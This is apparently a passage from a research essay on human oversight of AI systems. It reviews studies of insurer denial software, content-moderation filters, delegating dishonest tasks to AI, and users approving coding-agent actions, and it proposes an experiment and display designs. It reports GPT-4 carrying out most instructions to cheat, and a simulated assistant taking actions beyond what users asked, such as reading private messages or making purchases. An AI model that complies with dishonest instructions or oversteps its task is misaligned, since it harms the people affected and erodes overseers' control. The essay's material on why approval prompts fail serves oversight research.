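Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the patients' claims had never gone through PxDx.

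The judge did allow part of the case to continue. The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the system. The judge held that the promise could not mean that software decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors actually worked. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the patients still had to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of others, and the trial was set for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

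State legislatures have moved faster. Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* reports that California acted first and that Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed. More states passed laws in 2026. Many of these laws bar insurers from using AI as the only basis for a refusal. According to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, Iowa's law lets insurers use AI for a first review but not as the sole basis for refusing a request on medical grounds.

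An insurer could try to satisfy such a rule by adding a doctor who agrees with everything the software recommends. It could also argue that its software is not AI. Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Arizona's law avoids this second problem. According to the American Medical Association, earlier drafts concentrated on AI, but the final version requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and not rely solely on recommendations from any source.

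These laws have limited reach because many Americans get insurance through an employer. Monahan (2026) notes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that the federal law on employee benefits overrides much state law and offers patients few remedies.

The laws also differ in how easily a regulator could check compliance. Arizona requires "independent medical judgment", which a regulator can't observe directly. Maryland requires insurers to report refusals every quarter and lets its insurance commissioner investigate a sharp rise, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. That could expose a new system like PxDx, but not one that has refused claims at a steady rate for ten years. In Indiana, a health professional must review the patient's medical record before an insurer uses AI to reduce a claim to a cheaper billing code (Holland & Knight, 2026). A computer can at least log whether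 the reviewer opened the record and for how long.

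## Content moderation, where distance is added to protect the reviewer

Cigna's medical directors could refuse claims without opening patients' records because this saved time and money. Companies such as Facebook let content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay online, blur pictures, remove the colour or mute the sound to protect themselves from disturbing posts. Moderation is therefore a natural test of whether people judge harm less accurately or less cautiously when some of the details are hidden.

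### A few seconds for each post

Moderators check posts that users or software have reported against a written policy. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. Much of the material is dull, such as spam, but some of it shows violence or sexual abuse. In a survey of 160 moderators at an international company, just over a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress (Middlesex University, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*, 2025). The posts may not be the only cause, since moderators have told reporters that quotas and constant accuracy checks also stress them.

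### Grey and blurred pictures

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested two image filters on people doing real reviews. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) summarise the design and emotional results in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Everyone reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks. For the next two weeks, 76 reviewers saw images in greyscale and 37 saw them blurred. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which reviewers found frustrating. Neither filter changed negative feelings. Since everyone saw the unfiltered images first, reviewers may have felt better partly because they expected greyscale to help.

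Later researchers disagree on whether the trial's filters made reviewers less accurate. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) says that reviewers still caught the most violent images in greyscale, but cites the trial as evidence that blurring reduces accuracy. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that neither filter harmed performance.

Das and colleagues ran an experiment with online crowd workers, who each sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic or safe. Some workers saw images with a blur they could not change. Others could reduce a strong blur with a slider, or clear small areas by clicking or hovering over them.

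| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said such a job would leave them emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, cleared by clicking | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, cleared by hovering | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

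None of the three adjustable versions differed significantly from no blur in accuracy, and speed did not differ significantly between any of the six displays. A fixed blur removes information, whereas an adjustable one keeps it available but relies on the reviewer to make the effort to inspect it, as these workers seem to have done.

Workers who hovered over blurred images to reveal them reported significantly less exhaustion than those who saw unblurred images. Workers who adjusted the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings, but none of the adjustable displays clearly reduced negative feelings. The exhaustion questions asked workers to imagine doing this work as a job, though they had seen only nine images.

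### Whether the filters protect anyone

Lewitzka and colleagues found no protective effect from greyscale or blurring in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 309 people, few of whom had worked as moderators, to view 32 images in colour, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Most of the images were disturbing. Anxiety, mood and the number of unwanted memories afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose unmodified images, and about half of that group said they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who chose a filter fared no better overall.

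In the same experiment, people who saw blurred images felt no more distant from the scenes than people who saw clear ones, and they reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. McDonough's *No evidence of protection* describes an experiment in which 202 people did a similar task. Picturing bulletproof glass in front of the screen did not reduce their anxiety, bad moods or intrusive thoughts.

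All three of Lewitzka and colleagues' randomly assigned groups identified about 13.5 of the 14 clearest violations. This is only weak evidence that filters don't reduce accuracy, because the researchers had chosen images that people could recognise in every format. They also excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong, which could have removed people whom the blur had made much less accurate.

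Filters that hide more may protect reviewers better but give them less information. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, showed 280 people videos of car crashes and asked about the weather, the location and the number of cars. People who saw the original videos answered 22.4 of 30 questions correctly, compared with 21.1 in greyscale, 18.0 with a blur and 13.2 when software had turned the videos into cartoons. Six of ten negative emotions rose significantly after the original videos, and none did after the cartoons. The researchers tested each group's change separately, so the protective effect is less certain than the loss of accuracy. The accuracy questions also covered only what was in the videos, not whether it was harmful.

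One group saw pleasant clips, such as landscapes and baby animals, between the unfiltered crashes. Only one negative emotion rose significantly in this group, and the group's accuracy was 21.1. This suggests that employers might be able to protect reviewers without hiding anything. But *Awe versus aww*, which tested similar pictures during breaks with more than 300 experienced moderators, concluded that the accumulated strain of the work probably cancelled out most of the benefit.

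### Softer wording

Text is closer to what most AI overseers read. Park and colleagues asked 80 people, most of whom had never been moderators, to decide whether to keep or delete 100 Korean news comments, half of which were hateful. One comment blamed women for Korea's "downfall". Some participants saw a grey box in place of "women". For others, a language model had softened "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". Another group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

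The table shows each group's averages. Park and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of hateful comments deleted, and the two kinds of error can be calculated from those figures.

| What reviewers saw | Severity of the hateful comments (1 to 5) | Hateful comments kept, out of 50 | Harmless comments deleted, out of 50 | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 19 | 2 | 18.1 |
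| Target hidden | 3.56 | 23 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 25.2 |

All three changes made hateful comments seem significantly less severe, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in the share of hateful comments they deleted. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, such as the four extra hateful comments kept when the target was hidden. The group that could reveal the originals deleted more hateful comments and more harmless ones, which suggests that its members were more willing to delete comments but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

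Reviewers may have given softened comments lower severity ratings because the wording was milder. That would lower their estimate of *h*, the size of the harm, without changing *w*, how much they cared about it. Some participants who saw softened wording said they judged the whole argument instead of looking for insults, which may help explain why they took longer and deleted at least as many hateful comments. The changes did not improve mood or reduce fatigue.

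### Explanations written for the moderator

Companies can also add information to a post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems in which a language model handles easy cases and helps human moderators with hard ones by giving reasons or pointing out the relevant part of the policy.

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 454 crowd workers, who each judged 30 posts. Explanations written by the researchers raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points. Those written by GPT-3.5, an early language model, raised it by only 2.4, partly because GPT-3.5 explained only 60% of these posts correctly. When it described one toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of workers who saw its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Explanations also raised the typical time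 per post from about 11 seconds to about 15.

Professional moderators were harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) gave 25 Snapchat moderators 2,400 posts each. Highlighting the words that broke the policy and labelling what was wrong with them cut review time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy. Accuracy held up even for harmless posts wrongly labelled as violations. When moderators saw only a general policy rule beside the post, they were no faster, and most said they looked at the rule only when in doubt.

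These moderators may have resisted the wrong labels because they were experienced. Another possible reason is that their labels always flagged harm, which gave them something to check. GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that there was no harm, which gave reviewers a reason to stop looking. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which reason is right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar weakness in fact-checking, where people did worse than the comparison group when an AI's explanation was wrong.

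### Whether repeated exposure numbs reviewers

Even if hiding harm can make reviewers less accurate, showing it in full may make them more careful only for a while. People who see violence every day may get used to it, so that a picture that shocks them in their first week has little effect a year later. Half-hour experiments would then overestimate the value of vivid detail.

Moderators may get somewhat used to harmful content. TSPA, a professional association for people who do this work, lists a 2022 interview study of how moderators' startle response fades with experience. But moderators who startle less may still recognise harmful content and remove just as much of it.

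In *Awe versus aww*, moderators who had done the job longer had a stronger negative reaction to it, which simple numbing would not explain. They may have become more sensitive or just more exhausted. Either way, their distress is a poor guide to how strictly they apply the policy, as it was for drone crews.

There is better evidence that exposure can change what moderators believe. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) asked 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, to rate how interesting 16 COVID-19 headlines were. Later, the moderators judged whether those headlines and 32 new ones were accurate. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was about as large for false headlines as for true ones. A moderator who comes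 to believe a false claim is more likely to leave it up.

In the approval rule, this is an error in estimating *p*, the chance that a post is harmful, and it is weak evidence of whether violence comes to matter less to the moderator. A platform could measure numbing directly by putting the same violent posts back into a moderator's queue months apart and recording whether the moderator becomes less likely to remove them. The posts would have to be ones the moderator was unlikely to remember.

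### Posts without their context

Moderators can also lack information when nobody has hidden anything. They may see a post in translation or without the conversation around it, or they may not know the local slang. "See you on Friday" might be a threat if the writer has just posted a photograph of the recipient's house. An insult might be a joke between friends, or a quotation that the writer is condemning.

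Without context, a moderator can leave up a harmless-looking post that is actually a threat, or take down a harmless post because it quotes an ugly phrase. Zhang and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to mental shortcuts, which lead reviewers to miss prejudice that contains no offensive words and to remove harmless posts by or about minorities. Park and colleagues note that automated systems often wrongly flag posts that repeat hateful language to challenge it.

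In the experiments that allow a comparison, leaving harmful content up was a more common error than removing harmless content. Park and colleagues' participants, reading the original text, kept 19 of the 50 hateful comments and deleted two of the harmless ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people given accurate explanations misjudged 36% of the difficult toxic posts and 20% of the difficult harmless ones.

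Neither experiment shows what removing context does, because neither compared the same posts with and without it. Park and colleagues chose comments that people could understand without reading the news story. A direct test would show some moderators a post alone and others the whole thread, then count how often each group removed acceptable posts or left harmful ones up.

### From moderators to overseers of agents

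The drawback of a fixed blur probably applies to AI oversight too, since even a careful reviewer can't recognise tax papers that the display has left out. The success of adjustable blurs is less likely to carry over, because moderators are looking for harm and a blurred picture tells them there may be some to find. Someone approving an agent's clean-up is usually trying to finish a job, and a summary like "Remove stale temporary files" gives them no reason to open the full list.

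Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that a reader's task matters. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, those who first read the headlines for interest became more inclined to believe the false ones, but those who first read them to judge their accuracy did not. A developer who reads an agent's summary to see whether the work is done may be misled as easily as the moderators who read for interest, though nobody in the experiment was approving an action.

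AI overseers also see harm much less often than content moderators do. In Calabrese and colleagues' test, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who removed everything would have been right nine times out of ten. If each clean-up carries a 1% risk of harm, an overseer who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100, so ordinary experience does little to correct a habit of approving.

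Content moderation also differs from AI oversight in having a written policy, which may explain why Park and colleagues' participants could find a softened comment less hateful and still delete it. An overseer without such a policy may rely more on how serious an action feels, and so be swayed more by mild wording. Hiding the details usually doesn't protect the overseer, because a list of file names is tedious to read but rarely upsetting.

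## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

Evidence about content moderators can only suggest how people oversee AI, but researchers have also directly measured how people instruct AI systems, take their advice, approve their requests and check their work. None of these studies kept the action and the facts the same while varying only how abstractly the display described the action. A set of experiments on cheating comes closest, but it examined how people instruct a machine, not how they review its actions.

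### Asking a machine to cheat

Nearly all of Milgram's teachers continued to the maximum shock when someone else gave the shocks. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also become less honest when a machine acts for them. Participants saw the result of a die roll in private and reported it, ten times. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would make 60.

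The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Those who used a machine gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
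| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people went through the same conditions, but could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment. The fall in honesty therefore does not depend on forcing people to delegate.

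Köbis and colleagues explain the results by saying that cheating is uncomfortable because most people want to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule that turns every 2 into a 6 has explicitly asked for a lie, while someone using the dial can ask for profit without spelling out the lie. This explains the fall from 75% to 15%, but not the fall from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected, because writing a dishonest rule is as explicit as telling the lie oneself. Delegating itself seems to matter, even when the instructions are precise.

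Some people may also have been unsure what the machine would do. A participant who sets the dial near the middle might think that a lie is possible but not certain, which lowers *p*, the apparent chance of harm. This uncertainty is less likely to explain the choice of training examples, because when the researchers asked a separate group how a machine would behave after learning from each set, the most common answers were correct. Many people who used the dial also left little doubt about what the machine would do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated using the dial did so as much as they could.

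The experiment cannot show whether abstraction or some other difference between the dial and the rules made people less honest. "Maximize profit" is a more abstract instruction than a list of six rules, but the dial also took less effort, gave people less control and left them less certain of the result.

Giving instructions also differs from reviewing actions. A participant at the dial chooses to be vague and knows what there is to gain from it, whereas an overseer who reads "Remove stale temporary files" did not choose that wording and may not suspect that it hides anything. The situations are more alike if the overseer does suspect something but does not open the list of files, so that they can later say they did not know. These experiments do not show how often that happens, because no participant had to approve a machine's proposal.

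### Machines compared with human helpers

Köbis and colleagues found that people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to. They had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a machine. Participants later classified their own instructions, and about 25% asked for some cheating, close to the rate for people who wrote explicit rules. If machines made people feel especially distant from what they ask for, participants should have asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people.

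The researchers then ran a tax game in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income. The income carried a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, participants told machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%, a statistically significant but small difference. In the press release, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The two games suggest that a human helper creates nearly as much distance.

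Another of their experiments gives more support to the idea that machines are special. Participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. They could see how the agents had behaved, so a vague interface cannot explain the preference.

The larger difference was in how often the helpers complied. In the die-roll game, people carried out 42% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although obeying would have earned them a bonus. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, people carried out 26% and GPT-4 carried out 61%. GPT-4 and the other models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the comparison shows that an employer who replaces a human assistant with a machine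 loses someone who might have objected. The person who gives the instruction or approves the action may then be the only one who can refuse.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Taking advice from a machine is closer to reviewing its work. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation with ambiguous images, and to decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, and when it did, participants reversed their identifications and decisions. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

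The robot's physical presence changed participants' distance from their adviser but not from the people they might kill. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of distance from victims. It is better evidence of automation bias, or at least of too much trust in the robot's vision.

A participant who does not know that the robot's advice is random can sensibly change their mind when it disagrees with them. Suppose a participant identifies 70% of targets correctly and thinks the robot gets 80% right. If the two make their mistakes independently, the participant should expect to be right in only about 37% of their disagreements, so switching makes sense. If the robot is actually guessing, the participant is right in 70% of the disagreements, and switching lowers their accuracy. A participant who switches may therefore care a great deal about avoiding civilian deaths but greatly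 overestimate the robot's accuracy.

Researchers could test whether people simply defer to the robot or give civilian deaths too little weight by looking at which way they change their decisions. If they simply defer, they should switch from "kill" to "spare" as readily as the reverse, but if they give civilian deaths too little weight, they should be more willing to follow advice to kill than advice to spare.

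*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, found instead that participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality. None described following the advice blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these were participants' own accounts of their reasoning. They were also responding to a moral recommendation. An overseer who rejects a machine's values can still accept its description of the facts, such as the opinion Holbrook and colleagues' robot offered about who was an enemy.

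### How agent users decide what to read

The people who oversee AI most often today are probably those who use agents in their own work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them, and watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some did this deliberately because the task was unimportant, while others noticed only afterwards that they had done it. One person started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

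These users said they looked more closely when the stakes were high, and less closely when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. Salerno and colleagues heard much the same from 18 practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. About 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other permissions, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion.

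People who gave harm no weight would have no reason to sort requests by risk in this way. But sorting works only if the risk is clear from the request.

In the survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it. These are self-reports, so the real amount of skimming may well be higher.

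Many of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, so they reviewed the plan and left much of the later work unchecked. One said he did not care what the agent did in between. Developers had often spent a long time drafting the plan with the agent, which gave them a reason to trust it, but an agent may not follow even a good plan.

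The developers also used other shortcuts, such as taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming the output for anything odd, and trusting the agent when they did not know the subject. One gave two agents the same task and felt safer if they agreed. The researchers regard such habits as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. The developers did not use these shortcuts everywhere. One who worked on production software read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

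These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked for the researchers' employer. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so a plan may have been a better guide to the outcome than it would be for a job that runs for hours.

A plan is more abstract than the commands that carry it out. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports from Anthropic's data that users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Hyrax infers that people read the plans and approve the requests by reflex. Another possibility is that plans need changing more often, since a user may reject one because it misses a feature or takes a clumsy approach. Either way, people do not seem to approve something just because it is abstract.

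### Defects that passed the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that measured whether people caught mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that caused the supplied tests to fail, and in the other two it made a silent mistake, which the tests did not detect. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

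In one task, which was to add up a customer's charges, the agent's code left out refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 of the tasks with silent mistakes, and recorded how far people got in each.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
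|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 that people fixed by inspecting and editing the code |

In 43 tasks, the mistake remained. Participants skipped all extra checks in at most six of these. More often, they looked in the wrong place, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to check. In five tasks, they had the evidence in front of them but did not understand what it meant. This complicates any measure of inspection effort based on clicks or opened files.

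People rarely knew when they had missed a silent mistake. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the mistake, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they had not. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people.

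A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may exaggerate how quickly the effect wears off.

None of this measures *w*, the weight a person gives to harm. The code would never bill a real customer, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort. The experiment shows that people who are trying to check an agent's work, and believe they have, can still approve something wrong.

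### What a 97% approval rate can show

Companies that sell agents have far more data than any laboratory. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier company figure of 93%. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode describes people who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether overseers read requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. An overseer who reads them all and refuses exactly those ten approves 99%. One who reads none and refuses 30 at random approves only 97%, but on average stops less than one of the ten. Anthropic says that most requests are probably safe and routine. It also published the approval rate to support replacing these requests with its own automated check, so it had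 a reason to present approvals as a habit.

When researchers plant harmful requests, they know which ones people should have refused. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. This is strong evidence that approval prompts are a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about why people missed the commands. Testers who cared a great deal about the damage could still have missed commands that looked harmless, and those who approved plainly dangerous ones may have been tired or may not have worried about damage in a test.

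An Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This rises to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% over a similar range.

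Experienced users may have switched from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. If they had stopped caring, they should have interrupted less. But a user can interrupt an agent because it is slow or has misunderstood the job, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean more attention to harm. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

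### Approving what nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, which is a fuller description than many agents provide.

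One group had to approve or reject each of the 18 actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision. They approved the seven unrequested actions 40% of the time, ranging from 21% for a public post about the trip to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A second group saw only the requests that an AI reviewer had passed on to them, which included all seven, and approved 46%.

A third group first wrote rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. This rate is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the requests they would have refused. But even with those automatic refusals included, 60% of such actions went ahead, more than in either of the other groups.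 Yan could not determine why.

All three groups read the same descriptions, so the level of abstraction cannot explain the differences between them. Going beyond the task is also not always harmful, since many travellers would welcome a call to the airport. Actions that participants had said in advance the assistant should never take are more telling. Participants in the third group received requests for 56 such actions and approved 24.

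These participants knew what the action was and had objected to it earlier, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the result. They may have given the harm less weight when the request arrived. They may also have seen a good reason for the action in context, or not minded because the messages and money were imaginary. Yan did not ask how likely or how bad they thought the harm would be, and nobody can work out *w* without those estimates.

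### Fatigue, pressure and reasonable trust

The results of each of these studies could be explained without distance. In Anthropic's test, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, and fatigue is the most plausible explanation. Their distance from any possible victim was the same at the fiftieth request as at the first, so distance alone cannot explain the decline. Growing trust could also explain it, because someone who has seen dozens of harmless requests has some reason to expect another.

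Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how much evidence supports it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants may have relaxed after a single correct answer, which is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next task. Time pressure makes it harder to check the agent's work but doesn't change what anyone believes about the agent, and the practitioner with a three-hour deadline knew he was taking a chance.

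Automation bias best fits the cases where people had contrary evidence and still followed the machine. That may describe those who abandoned their own view of a target, or who ran a test that exposed a mistake but did not recognise it. The second group may also have lacked the skill to read the result. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. Their position paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation, and the six-task experiment was too short to test their claim.

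Distance could still add to any of these effects. A tired reviewer might skip a request about a stranger's files sooner than one about a colleague's. We can't tell from these studies, because none varied who would bear the harm or how far away that person was. For now, the better-supported explanations are that overseers lack relevant facts, check too little or check the wrong things. There is much less evidence that they know the risk and give it too little weight.

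### The missing experiment

To test the effect of abstraction, researchers would have to vary how abstractly an action is described without changing what people know about it. This is hard because abstract descriptions usually leave things out. For example, describing "delete the folder named tax" as "free up space on the shared drive" removes the hint that an accountant might be affected.

One solution is to give all participants the same fact sheet before the request. The sheet would list whose files the agent will delete, what the company gains, how likely an accident is and what harm it would cause. Participants would have to answer questions about the sheet correctly before going on. Half would then see a request that gives the purpose, such as "Make room on the shared drive", and half would see one that gives the means, such as "Delete 1,240 files from four folders". The fact sheet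 would stay on screen beside the request.

Each participant would decide whether to approve a series of clean-ups that each save $40 and carry a 1% risk of a loss, with the size of the loss varying. Under the approval rule, a neutral overseer stops approving once the loss exceeds $4,000, because 1% of $4,000 is $40. Someone who stops at $5,000 has a *w* of 0.8, and someone who stops at $8,000 has a *w* of 0.5. The researchers could scale the sums down to cents and take any losses from another participant's real earnings, so that approving a bad request would hurt somebody.

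In tests of construal-level theory, people rated abstract descriptions of everyday activities as more pleasant than concrete ones. A separate group should therefore rate beforehand how agreeable the requests sound, and the researchers should use pairs with equal ratings. They should also tell half of each group that the job is to save space and the other half that it is to protect the company's records, since the theory predicts opposite effects for the two goals. After each decision, the researchers would ask participants to estimate the chance of an accident, to check whether the wording had changed their beliefs despite the fact sheet.

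| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People accept larger losses under the abstract wording, and both groups give the same odds | Abstraction makes people underweight harm |
| They accept larger losses but also think an accident is less likely | The wording changes beliefs about risk |
| The effect reverses when the goal is to protect records | Abstraction strengthens whatever people see as the point of the task |
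| The wording matters only when the fact sheet is behind a link | Abstract wording discourages people from looking |
| The wording makes no difference in either version | Abstract wording does little harm by itself in this task |

Testing the link in the fourth row would require a second version of the experiment, in which participants choose whether to open the fact sheet. A third version could test remoteness separately from abstraction by varying whether the people who could be harmed are in the same building or in another country.

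Such an experiment would need many more people than studies of agent users have had. Researchers would need about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of 0.2 between two wordings, and more to compare the two goals. They would need about 5,000 if the difference were as small as the effect of time on abstraction in the 78-laboratory replication. Agent companies could easily reach those numbers by varying the wording of harmless test requests, provided their users had agreed to take part.

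If the experiment found no difference, one-line summaries could still be unsafe, because real ones leave out facts that the experiment supplies. The result would suggest adding those facts rather than changing the abstract wording.

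## How oversight displays can show harm, and what trials of them found

A display that supplies missing facts should help an overseer who would have refused a harmful action if they had known about the harm. Some designers hope the right display will also make overseers care more about the harm. Researchers have begun to test such displays on people overseeing AI, but the evidence for several proposed designs still comes from other kinds of work.

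### The moral buffer

*Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (Cummings, 2004) examined weapons so automated that they need a person only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) defined a moral buffer as a form of distancing that lets people separate themselves morally from their actions. A screen can create one by making the consequences feel remote or by making the computer seem to be in charge.

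Cummings's main example is a missile that commanders can launch from over 1,000 miles away and redirect to a different target within minutes. Strikes with older missiles took months to plan, and the missiles could not change course after launch. Cummings feared that commanders would choose new targets less carefully and feel that they had only followed the computer's recommendation. She also criticised a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it might make planning deaths feel like a game.

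Cummings relied on Milgram's experiments and on the military writer Dave Grossman, rather than comparing planners who saw the dog with planners who did not. Grossman reports virtually no cases of soldiers refusing to fire from far away, but Campo's later interviews with drone crews found people who had avoided or prevented strikes.

Another of her cases is a clear example of information loss. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, when it was actually climbing. A more sombre screen would not have corrected their mistake, because the display did not show how fast the plane's altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during combat.

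### Seven designs

The table lists seven designs, the problem that each mainly treats, and whether researchers have tested it on people overseeing AI.

| Design | Problem it mainly treats | Tested on AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming who and what an action affects, and whether anyone can undo it | Information loss | Partly: exact details, but not reversibility alone |
| Giving the underlying items beside the summary | Information loss | Yes |
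| Staged disclosure, with details on request | Low inspection effort | Not separately; borrowed from content moderation |
| Sampling some cases for full review | Low inspection effort | Used in one field study, which did not measure errors caught |
| Counts with denominators | Information loss | No; the case for them is statistical |
| Pauses and forced first judgements | Low inspection effort | On AI advice and AI-written plans, but not on approving an agent's actions |
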